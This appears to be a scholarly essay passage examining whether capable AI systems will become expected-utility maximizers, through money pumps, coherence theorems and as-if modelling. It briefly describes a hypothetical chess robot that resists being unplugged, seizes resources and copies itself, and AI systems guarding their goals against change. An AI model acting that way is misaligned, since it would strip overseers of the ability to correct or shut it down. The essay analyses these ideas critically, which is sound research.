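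The percentages also depend on difficult judgments. Two members of Smart's team coded each paper, and on the utility question the pairs agreed 84.2% of the time. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 87% of the papers would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.365. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.428. The scores for the preferences question were similar, with a kappa of 0.467 and an alpha of 0.373. Another version of kappa, which allows for lopsided answers, was higher, at 0.685 for the utility question. Smart and colleagues say they do not claim to have developed an objective survey. A second team would probably find utility maximization in most of the same papers, but not necessarily in 87% of them.

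Smart and colleagues also discuss researchers who fitted utilities to language models' answers and reported that more capable models conform better to the axioms. They ask whether this is surprising, given that developers train the models "according to the axioms of rational choice theory".

This view has some merit. A reward model ranks the possible answers to a prompt completely and without cycles, even if the raters' choices were less orderly. A language model that learned to track the scores would acquire some of that consistency. An engineer who treats the maximizer as a design target might welcome this, but the consistency would be partly the developers' work, and so weaker evidence that intelligence brings coherence by itself.

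But a scalar reward guarantees much less order than the suggestion needs. A reward model scores answers to prompts, and its scores for one prompt put no limits on its scores for another. Imagine three prompts that ask a language model which fruit it prefers:

| Prompt | Answer scoring 1 | Answer scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plum or pear? | plum | pear |
| Pear or apple? | pear | apple |
| Apple or plum? | apple | plum |

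This is a valid reward function, and a network that maximized it would express circular preferences. A network's choices between fruits will be consistent only if the raters' judgments are consistent across prompts or the network generalizes consistently from what it has learned. The Bradley–Terry formula does not guarantee either condition. Next-token prediction involves no reward model, and much of the text it uses comes from people, who often violate the axioms.

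Smart and colleagues coded papers and trained no models, so their survey can't show how much of the order in a network's choices comes from preference training. An experimenter could find out by giving a network the same choices before and after that training. If its answers were just as orderly before, the reward model could not be the cause.

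## The view that capable systems will come to maximize expected utility

Several writers on AI risk have predicted that highly capable systems will become expected-utility maximizers even if nobody builds them to be. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate the expected-utility axioms can lose things it values for nothing in return, and that a competent agent would stop accepting such losses. This is a prediction about how AI systems will develop, so it could turn out to be false.

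### Omohundro on self-improving systems

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this prediction in 2007 and 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will try to improve themselves, express their goals as a utility function, and act more like the rational agent of economics. Omohundro derives more worrying drives from these, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates them with a chess-playing robot that nobody meant to be dangerous. The robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to steal resources and copy itself onto other machines.

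In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) expected economists' model of a rational agent to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people". He thought the name *Homo economicus* ironic, since the model describes humans rather badly. The Allais choices therefore don't count against his view, but he has to explain why machines would become coherent when people have not.

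Omohundro's example is a bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car and took it for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny cars, the males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring, and the flaw would have died out. Evolution removes only the flaws that cause trouble in situations animals meet. Similarly, he argued, market competition removes only the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. By contrast, a self-improving AI would examine its own design for every possible vulnerability, and would have a reason to remove even those that nobody had exploited yet.

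Omohundro thought this argument was stronger than one that starts from the axioms, because it is hard to show that an AI with a complicated history will satisfy any particular list of them, and easier to show that violating them wastes resources. He called a flaw a vulnerability if it uses up resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view, and he claimed as a theorem that a system without vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

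Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, so his argument assumes that systems have goals and does not explain how they come to have them. He also says that a system will want to eliminate its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, tests it against people, noting that humans are certainly not expected-utility maximizers and don't often try to become more rational. Omohundro can reply that people can't rewrite their own brains, but then his prediction covers only systems that can examine and rewrite themselves.

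### The money pump

The standard example of a costly violation is a preference that runs in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that each of these preferences is strong enough for it to pay a penny to get the option it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers:

| Offer | Agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A and 1p | C | 1p |
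| B in exchange for C and 1p | B | 2p |
| A in exchange for B and 1p | A | 3p |

The agent wanted each of these trades, but it now has what it started with and is 3p poorer. The trader can then repeat the cycle. The summary of the philosopher Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book on whether such losses show irrationality, gives a version in which only the last trade costs money, and the agent still ends up poorer.

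The best-known use of the argument in writing about AI is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. The options in his example are onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza. He doesn't claim that any of the three tastes best, and any of the six ways to rank them without ties would stop the loss. He calls the agent's behaviour a "dominated strategy" because the agent could have done strictly better by keeping the pizza and the penny.

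One could object that an agent with circular preferences has no settled standard by which losing a penny makes it worse off. Yudkowsky answers that the penny can stand for time, or for anything else the agent could have used to get things it wants. So the argument works only if the agent has at least one non-circular preference, for more of some resource over less.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this particular pump. Suppose it knows that three offers are coming and that trading ends when it refuses one. It can tell that if it accepts B, it will then pay for A and finish with A, 3p poorer. It would rather keep C, having paid only 1p. So it buys C, refuses B, and ends up with something it prefers to what it had. Philosophers have therefore looked for pumps that work even on an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

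Yudkowsky also built a pump for the independence axiom, using a simplified version of the Allais choices. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, though this second pair is just the first with the chances halved. We show her a switch set to "$1 million for certain" and tell her that we will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets whichever gamble the switch is set to. Before the toss she is in effect choosing between the 50% chance and the 45% chance, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and she pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone. (She too can save her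 money if she foresees that she will change her mind.)

Yudkowsky thinks these examples belong to a large family of results that all point towards expected utility. He concedes in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist.

### The missing argument for continuity

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reconstructs the argument for this view in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) in order to check it. He calls an agent exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. The argument's first premise is that agents who violate any of the four axioms are exploitable. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans, will not be exploitable. Together they imply that such an AI will satisfy all four axioms and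 therefore, by the representation theorem, choose as if maximizing expected utility. Bales adds a separate premise, that knowing this would help us predict what the AI does, and rejects it, arguing that any behaviour fits some utility function.

Bales finds that nobody has produced an exploitability argument for continuity, the axiom that any outcome, however good or terrible, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. An agent that violates continuity might want to go on a trip but prefer to stay home rather than accept any risk of death, however small. It would still rather pay a penny for a perfectly safe trip than stay home. By transitivity, it prefers the safe trip that costs a penny to a free trip with any risk of death, so it will pay the penny to remove a risk of 10%, 0.1%, or one in a trillion.

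The agent hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish, because its penny buys a smaller chance of the outcome it most wants to avoid. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploited" and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid being exploited in this way. His example is an AI that promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number who suffer. It might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler probably couldn't easily take advantage of such a system by promising it infinite value for £100, since the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could buy a better chance of infinite value somewhere else.

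The argument can work without continuity. Mathematicians have had models of agents that violate it since the 1950s. In the simplest, an agent ranks several utility functions by priority and uses a lower one only to break ties in those above it. Bales worries that models with so few axioms may tell us little about behaviour. He also suggests keeping continuity as an explicit simplifying assumption. The gap weakens the claim of a proof more than it weakens the fears behind it, since an AI that put its own survival strictly ahead of everything else would violate continuity and still be worrying.

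### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

The other premise rests on how much effort will go into making AI competent. Developers will work to improve their systems, the market will favour the better ones, and AI systems will probably help to build their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make exploitable systems rarer. Bales accepts that they would make AI less exploitable but doubts that they would eliminate exploitability. He focuses mostly on such outside pressures because he thinks it unclear whether AI systems would rewrite themselves as Omohundro expected.

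Company boards face fierce commercial competition, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose a board of three is choosing between plans X, Y and Z, and its members rank them like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company's three-member board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol in favour of X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice in favour of Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob in favour of Z over X. Each member ranks the options consistently, but the board's preferences form a cycle. If X, Y and Z were office buildings, a landlord could in theory keep charging the company to move from one to the next indefinitely.

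Because companies still use majority voting, Bales infers that the danger is small in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. He makes a similar point about democracies, whose preferences can become circular as one government replaces another. Omohundro distinguishes flaws that competitors already exploit from flaws that a forward-looking agent would find, but this doesn't fully answer Bales. Scholars have known about voting cycles since the eighteenth century, and directors who wanted to get rid of them could change the rules. However, a board's circular preferences come from disagreement between members who are each consistent, and a single AI system might have no such reason to keep its own circular preferences. Bales offers the example only as a reason for scepticism.

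A money pump also requires an exploiter who knows which of the AI's preferences are circular, wants to take advantage of them, and has the goods to trade. If the circle involves a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from it. Coherence also doesn't protect against the usual ways of taking advantage of people, which are force, fraud and knowing more than they do. A perfectly coherent investor can still buy a worthless gold mine from a liar. Bales does allow that AI may be unusual in this respect, because an adversary could get hold of a system's source code. Someone with a private copy of a system could search it for circular preferences before trading with the original.

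Making a system coherent also has drawbacks. Effort spent tidying its preferences could instead go into teaching it about the stock market, which might protect it better. Exact maximization is also computationally infeasible for many problems. The most interesting drawback Bales describes arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and removes the cycle by giving the successor a preference for A over C. The successor will then be willing to give up resources to exchange C for A. Because the original AI prefers C to A, it will see the successor as spending resources to make things worse.

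This drawback is especially awkward for Omohundro, who expects AI systems to protect their utility functions because a successor with different goals would act badly by the present system's standards. By the same reasoning, an incoherent system has a motive to protect its incoherent preferences. It would have to weigh adopting one unwelcome preference against continuing to cycle among its options, and it might still decide that the unwelcome preference is better.

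Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full coherence plausibly outweigh the advantages. He measures neither, so he has done more to show that the premise lacks support than that it is false. Its defenders can also adopt a weaker version. Yudkowsky already accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argued that if a powerful AI acted incoherently only in ways too subtle for humans to notice, we might as well treat it as coherent, since it would look coherent to us. Bales considers a similar idea, that an AI might behave as if maximizing expected utility in the situations it is most likely to meet, or where humans could otherwise exploit it.

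An observer who never sees an AI waste anything has some evidence that it is competent. She can conclude that it looks like an expected-utility maximizer only if she also knows that every other kind of agent would eventually waste something where she could see it.

### Thornley's objection about completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023, as Bales reports, that no exploitability argument for completeness works when applied to AI. An agent with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, can avoid every sure loss without being an expected-utility maximizer.

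Writers on AI risk often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or be liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found none that proves this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only her beliefs, not her preferences.

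The strongest candidate argument for this view is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, though he admits that he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. Roughly, the theorem shows that a policy for acting on one's observations avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't justify expecting completeness.

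Even if incomplete preferences contain no circle, there may be no utility function that represents them. The person who can't rank a life as a lawyer (A) against a life as a clarinettist (B) is an example. She prefers A+, the lawyer's life with an extra £100, to A, but has no preference between B and A or between B and A+. Because she has no preference in either comparison, a utility function would have to give B the same number as both A and A+. But she prefers A+ to A, so A+ has to get a higher number than A.

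Suppose she holds A+ and someone offers her B for it. She has nothing against the exchange, so she might accept. If she is then offered A for B, she might accept for the same reason. She would then have traded A+ for A, losing £100 and gaining nothing.

Unlike circular preferences, hers never require her to trade. They allow her to accept or refuse each offer, so she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+ for B, the policy forbids A, because A is worse than A+. She therefore refuses the second trade and remains a clarinettist, which is fine with her because she doesn't prefer A to B.

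The policy won't make her act against her preferences if she plans ahead. Suppose she gives up A+ and then has to choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A+. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers X to Y. But in that case Y is also worse than A+, by transitivity. Both options are then worse than A+, so if she had looked ahead she would never have given it up. The same reasoning applies to longer sequences of choices. It assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict what she will do later. An agent that lacks this knowledge or foresight may well lose money, but not necessarily because of its preferences.

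Thornley's objection affects more than the completeness axiom because, as he points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences. If nothing forces an AI to rank every pair of options, those pumps may not force it to satisfy the other axioms either. An agent with circular strict preferences can still be exploited. But many agents without circular preferences also can't be represented by a utility function, and Omohundro's argument from circular preferences doesn't apply to them.

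### Replies to Thornley

Some small theorems follow from the assumption that an agent can't be money-pumped. Suppose an agent can name a price for every exchange of one state of the world for another, either an amount it would pay or an amount it would need in compensation. It would pay 5p to go from state 1 to state 2, and 3p to go from state 2 to state 3. If it would then return to state 1 for nothing, it would end up where it started, 8p poorer. So an agent that can't be pumped must demand compensation for going back. This theorem is about avoiding losses, but it assumes complete preferences, because the agent must be able to name a price for every exchange, which the clarinettist can't do.

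Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness works for his purposes. He wants to model how an AI behaves, whereas Thornley asks whether it will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales doesn't develop the point, but the argument might be that someone who sees the clarinettist choose B over A+, and then keep B when offered A, can describe both choices with a utility function that assigns 3 to B, 2 to A+ and 1 to A. But the observer can't rely on those numbers to predict her next choice, because if she starts afresh tomorrow with the same options, she may just as well keep A+.

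The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks many critics have attacked the wrong theorem. In a comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he points out that Yudkowsky's essay never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and he calls it debatable whether that result is a coherence theorem at all. The theorems he has in mind, which include Wald's and Savage's, derive an agent's probabilities along with its utilities. Roughly, he says, they show that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer or wastes resources. But Thornley's objection applies to both, since Savage's theorem does not cover losses and Wald's assumes complete preferences. Until someone proves a theorem that covers losses without assuming complete preferences, the claim that competence requires expected-utility maximization is a conjecture, and anyone who uses it to forecast AI behavior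 should treat it as one.

An example in Yudkowsky's essay gives some reason to take the conjecture seriously. A hospital administrator called Robert spends a fixed budget on saving lives. Suppose he refuses to say how many old people's lives are worth one child's. In one department, he moves money to save two more children and eight fewer old people. In another, he makes a change that saves two more old people and one fewer child. Together, the changes save one more child and six fewer old people. If he had made half of the first change and skipped the second, he would have saved one more child and only four fewer old people. Two more old people died than necessary because he exchanged lives at different rates in the two departments.

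To avoid this kind of waste, Robert has to spend as though he had a consistent rate of exchange, even though his preferences are incomplete. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this. So if an agent plans all its decisions together, avoids dominated plans, and can divide its options finely enough, it will choose as if it had complete preferences over the things it trades off.

The rate is arbitrary, though, because many rates would avoid waste and Robert's preferences don't single one out. He might settle on another next year. The result also depends on how much he plans at once. If he plans one department at a time, he can be efficient within each department but still wasteful between them. To guarantee consistency everywhere, he would have to choose a single policy for the rest of his life, which Savage thought utterly ridiculous for a human being. An AI could plan on a larger scale than a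 hospital administrator, but how much larger, and whether it would care about waste across all its decisions, are empirical questions.

### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in 2021 for the weaker claim that coherence arguments reveal a pressure on agents to become more coherent, but don't show that any agent will become fully coherent. This claim is easier to defend because it allows for the drawbacks of becoming more coherent, and because an incoherent agent loses out only in certain situations, which may never arise. Bales reaches a similar view. He thinks the risk of being exploited is at least likely to push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximization, though this doesn't imply that it will get particularly close.

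Any pressure towards coherence needs a mechanism. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is training, but training can push the network towards coherence only if incoherence lowers the network's score.

That requires situations where incoherence lowers the score to come up often enough in training. Suppose developers train a network to trade in a simulated market, and score it by the money it has at the end of each session. The network has a circular preference that loses it 3p when certain offers come up, but they come up in only one session in 10,000, so the average loss is 0.0003p a session. If the network also misjudges prices in a way that loses it 2p every session, that loss is nearly 7,000 times as large, and training will mostly correct the mistake about prices. If the offers never come up, the circular preference has no effect on the score.

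The score must also cover the whole series of choices. If a rater who shares the network's circular preferences judges each trade separately, every trade will get a good score, and training will strengthen the preferences that a money pump exploits. Scoring the final balance would avoid this, because the lost money would lower the network's score however sensible each trade looked.

Even with the right score, the network might learn something narrower than coherence, such as a rule never to buy back what it sold earlier in the session. That rule would stop the loss but leave its circular preferences unchanged, and they could affect its choices again where the rule doesn't apply. Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences similarly restricts which trades an agent accepts without adding to its preferences. What the network learns about trading may also not affect its other preferences, such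 as any it has about being switched off. Bales notes that one might expect a system trained with current methods to approximate an expected-utility maximizer in environments similar to those it was trained in.

In these respects, training is more like the evolution of Omohundro's bird than the self-improvement he described. It corrects flaws that cause trouble in the situations that come up and leaves the rest. Omohundro expected machines to become more coherent than animals because they would look for their own flaws before anyone exploited them. High scores alone would not make a network such a machine. It would need goals to serve, an accurate picture of its own preferences, and some way to change those preferences or influence how its successors are trained. It would also have to conclude that removing a flaw was worth giving up one of its present preferences.

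## The view that expected utility is a useful model

Someone who thinks the link between competence and coherence is unproved can still use expected utility to think about AI systems. On this view, calling an AI system an expected-utility maximizer is a simplification, like treating a planet as a single point when calculating its orbit. People who use the model know it is false, and they should keep it only as long as it predicts well.

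On this view, expected utility theory is what economists call an as-if model, one meant to predict behaviour but not to describe the process that produces it. The classic statement comes from Friedman and Savage's 1948 paper on risk-taking, quoted in Moscati's *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (2023). They wrote that people making certain decisions "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and that it made no difference whether psychologists could find any sign of the calculation. A process model is meant to describe how people reach their choices. As a process model, Bernoulli's theory would mean that gamblers calculate the expected utility of every option in their heads, which few economists believe.

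Bales makes the same distinction for AI. The claim that a system maximizes expected utility could mean that it contains probabilities and utilities and calculates with them, or only that it acts as if it did. He works with the weaker claim because he wants to predict behaviour. A modeller who follows him doesn't need to find a utility function among a network's billions of numbers, but can defend the model only by its predictions.

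### Frictionless planes and faultless reasoners

Physicists studying motion imagine a ball rolling on a plane without friction. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, calls this a Galilean idealization, a deliberate simplification that makes some feature of the world easier to study. Lee also cites Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws, which treats the sun as motionless although the earth's pull moves it slightly. Physicists know what they have left out and can put it back when they need more accuracy.

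The sociologist Max Weber recommended treating people in a similar way. To analyse a stock-exchange panic, he proposed first working out what the traders would have done if they had stayed calm, then attributing the difference between that and what they actually did to panic. He compared this to assuming a perfect vacuum in physics, and he denied that it required him to believe people are mostly rational.

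Savage's perfectly consistent person differs from a physicist's frictionless surface because Savage used it as a standard for how people should choose. Physicists don't consider it a mistake when a real ball slows down. But when Savage's own choices in the Allais problem violated his postulates, he considered the choices mistaken and changed them to fit.

The philosopher Donald Davidson changed his mind about how to treat rationality. In the 1950s he and Patrick Suppes tested an expected-utility model on people in the laboratory. They had to get around the problem that a choice depends on both the chooser's beliefs and her desires, so that an experimenter who knows neither can't easily infer them from what she chooses. They adopted a method of Frank Ramsey's. Find an event E such that a person is indifferent between winning $11 if E happens and winning $11 if it doesn't. If she maximizes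 expected utility, then

P(E)u($11) + P(not E)u($0) = P(E)u($0) + P(not E)u($11),

which rearranges to

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [u($11) − u($0)] = 0.

She would rather have $11 than nothing, so the second bracket isn't zero and the first must be. She therefore thinks E is exactly 50% likely, and the experimenter can use E in further gambles to measure her utilities.

The method assumes that she maximizes expected utility and that $11 is worth the same to her in both gambles. Davidson and Suppes treated such assumptions as practical simplifications that the evidence could overturn, and the model's predictions did fail. Lee reports that this failure led Davidson to give up experimental psychology. Davidson later argued that a creature has to be broadly rational to have beliefs and desires at all, which makes rationality a condition of interpreting anyone and no longer a hypothesis about them. Lee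 prefers Davidson's earlier approach, which is also better for forecasting what an AI system will do, because forecasters need to be able to find out that they are wrong.

An engineer building a trading program can still use expected utility as a norm, and fix the program if it keeps buying back what it has just sold. But a forecaster who predicted that the program wouldn't do this can't defend the forecast by calling the program irrational. The forecaster has to treat expected utility as an idealization, like the frictionless plane in physics, and explain what makes the program depart from it.

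Some of the variation in a language model's answers could plausibly be treated as noise in an expected-utility analysis. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and it may also favour whichever option comes first. An experimenter can reduce these effects by asking each question many times, with the options in both orders, and averaging the answers. But an average exists whether or not there is a settled preference behind it. Someone who tosses a coin every morning to choose between tea and coffee will in the long run appear indifferent between them, even if she has never thought about which she likes. Averaging also hides variation that matters when the model is used. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time, a forecast that it will choose A is wrong three times in ten.

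The philosopher Uskali Mäki, whose view Moscati discusses, thinks false assumptions can be useful because they isolate a mechanism that also operates in the real world. Moscati objects that a scientist would already have to know roughly what the real mechanism is to build such a model on purpose, and decision theorists don't. But a physicist can notice that a ball rolls further each time she polishes the surface without knowing any law of motion. Similarly, if a network's choices fit the expected-utility model better each time researchers remove a known disturbance, this is some evidence that the model has isolated something real.

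### What the utilities stand for

Even if the model predicts well, there is still a dispute over whether its utilities refer to anything in the chooser. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) defends mentalism, the view that the preferences and beliefs in economic theories are real mental phenomena, as real as electrons. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences and beliefs only redescribes what people do.

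Dietrich and List argue against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to test economic theories only against people's choices, and considered two theories equivalent if they imply the same choices. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. An archaeologist may have only broken pots as evidence, but her theory is about the people who used them. They also see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices forever, since physicists have learned to detect particles that were once purely theoretical. This second point is especially relevant to neural networks, because researchers with access to a network can record every number it computes, which gives them much more evidence than an economist gets from watching a shopper.

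In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the behaviourist reading. People choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse and after long thought, and researchers have also usefully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. She sees an advantage in a theory that treats psychology as a black box and covers any creature whose choices are consistent. On this reading, the theory could also cover a network whose choices are consistent.

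Thoma also argues that the mentalist's explanations are worse than they look. We ordinarily explain why a woman drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee. But the theory requires preferences over much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. It is implausible that she has a separate attitude to each such outcome.

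Even Thoma's version can't completely ignore the chooser's mind, because the modeller has to describe the options as the chooser understands them. If a man turns down fish and then orders the sole, he may be inconsistent, or he may not know that sole is a fish. The same problem comes up whenever an experimenter rewords a question for a language model, because the network may treat two wordings of what she considers one option as different options.

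Moscati rejects both readings. Dietrich and List think we should provisionally accept whatever mental states our best theory of choice refers to, but Moscati replies that there is no single best theory. Some respectable theories explain choices by preferences between gambles, while others explain the same choices by simple rules of thumb. He would keep the psychological vocabulary without assuming that it refers to anything in a person's head, because it helps theorists organize their thinking and work out what would happen if the person's tastes changed. He calls this "as-if mentalism".

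Okasha argues that the right reading depends on the purpose: the mentalistic reading is better for describing behaviour, but normative uses of the theory require the behaviouristic one. The second claim fits Buchak's point that a person can obey the axioms without having a prior utility function to maximize. If the advice is only to keep her preferences consistent, utilities that summarize those preferences are enough.

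AI risk arguments mostly try to describe what systems will do, so by Okasha's test they need the mentalistic reading. Bales's view that the inner workings don't matter for prediction holds if we already know that a system acts like a maximizer in every situation, but tests cover only some situations. Two networks could give identical answers in every test, one because it compares outcomes and the other because it imitates what careful people write. The same utility function would summarize both sets of answers, but the networks might behave very differently in a situation that no careful person has written about. To predict what either would do there, a forecaster needs some view about what produced its answers.

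### What a representation theorem can't establish

A representation theorem isn't enough to support this view. If a network's choices satisfy the axioms, the theorem provides a utility function that represents them. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such a function doesn't necessarily show what the network wants. Similarly, being able to represent a cash machine as a hard-working human bank teller doesn't make that description true.

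In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. Because his choices haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

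According to Meacham and Weisberg, the objection that no mind could work like this relies on a further assumption about how beliefs and desires produce choices, which the theorem does not supply. Common sense and a century of psychology can help us with this assumption for people, but we have much less to go on for neural networks.

A defender of the model could make the weaker claim that people, or networks, approximately satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough, and they think it is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction does better. They think several theories do better for human beings, including prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and distort probabilities, so they might treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Some economists still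 defend expected utility against these rivals. Prospect theory also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit past choices better even if it is no closer to the truth. A fairer test is how well each theory predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

Another way to keep the theory is to broaden what counts as utility. Some people drive three miles further to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, and spend more on the extra driving than they save. We could say that such a driver loves a bargain, so her utility is higher after all. Meacham and Weisberg object that if utility includes every impulse and bad habit, it becomes "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". She then maximizes utility by definition, so we learn nothing about her by saying that she does.

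### The objection that every behaviour fits

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this problem to challenge the inference from coherence to danger. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, Shah reasons that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing one doesn't show that a system has goals. The reply accepts this logic but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace, who also defends such a connection, restates his objection in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with the example of a creature that just twitches.

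Bales shows that even choices that seem to run in a circle fit some utility function. A trader swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Suppose we count a banana at the time of the first trade as a different outcome from a banana at the time of the second. We can then give her these utilities, with each penny worth 1:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
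|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Banana | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If she makes all three trades, she has the banana at time 1, the carrot at time 2 and the apple at time 3, for a total of 15 − 3 = 12. She gets 5 if she keeps the apple throughout, 5 − 1 = 4 if she stops after the first trade, and 10 − 2 = 8 if she stops after the second. Making all three trades is therefore her best option, and her preferences no longer form a cycle.

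This may be legitimate. A woman who wants a banana at breakfast, a carrot at lunch and an apple with her tea would make the same trades, and would be sensible to pay for them. We can't tell from the three trades alone whether someone's preferences are circular or depend on the time of day.

But another choice could show that the relabelled utility function is wrong. Suppose we give her a banana at time 1, offer to swap it for a carrot for a penny, and make no further offers. According to the table, keeping the banana is worth 5 and swapping it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the function predicts that she will refuse. If she always prefers carrots to bananas, strongly enough to pay a penny, she will accept.

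The serious problem starts if she accepts and we relabel again. We could say that a carrot at time 1 is worth more on days when she began with a banana, and after the next surprise we could add the weather. Savage warned against this habit when he discussed hidden motives, and here it has no limit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that if an outcome can include everything that has happened so far, we can always choose a utility function that ranks the actual history above every other.

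### Deciding in advance what counts

Bales's reply is to limit which utility functions we may attribute to the system, so that some behaviour no longer fits any of them.

For the fruit trader, we might decide in advance that only the fruit and money she has at the end of the day matter, and that more money is better. Her 3p loss then refutes the model. The sensible woman's purchases would refute it too, so this rule is too strict for anyone who cares about mealtimes. If outcomes also include the time of day, the model can account for the sensible woman's purchases, and the extra offer could still refute it. If outcomes include the complete history, the extra offer can no longer refute the model. The modeller has to choose something in between and justify that choice without relying on the behaviour she is trying to explain.

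She also has to limit the beliefs she attributes to the system. Suppose a chess program gives away its queen for nothing, and we assume it assigns utility 1 to winning and 0 to anything else. We could still call it a perfect maximizer by claiming it was certain that its opponent would then resign. Bales suggests assuming that advanced systems will have fairly accurate beliefs, which would rule out that claim.

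Bales suggests that one could justify limits on the utility function by studying present training methods, if future systems are likely to descend from them, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. Training gives some reason to expect certain functions more than others. If developers score a program on whether its code works, they have some reason to describe it as caring about working code, but little reason to describe it as caring about the exact sequence of keystrokes. But a network can earn high scores without learning what its developers intended, as did the program that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin.

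Bales admits that these limits reduce the original appeal of the argument from coherence, which seemed to predict how advanced AI would behave from almost no assumptions. If we first have to know what such systems are likely to want, most of the argument still has to be made. He describes a utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, with no restriction on where, when or how many. One could plausibly argue that a system with this function, like Omohundro's chess robot, would try to survive and gather resources. But that argument depends heavily on the system always wanting to win more games, which the axioms don't require. They are equally compatible with a system that wants to win one game and then stop.

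### More plans than anyone can compare

Even when we know a system's goal, finding the best way to achieve it may take too long. Suppose a planner faces 60 yes-or-no decisions whose effects interact, so it can't settle any of them separately. It has 2⁶⁰ possible plans, or about a billion billion. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 36 years to score them all. With 80 decisions, it would need about 38 million years.

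Some problems can be solved without checking every plan. But many others are "NP-hard", which means that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* that this limit applies to neural networks and to every known kind of computer, including quantum computers. Any finite system that faces the full range of such problems will therefore fail to maximize exactly in some of them.

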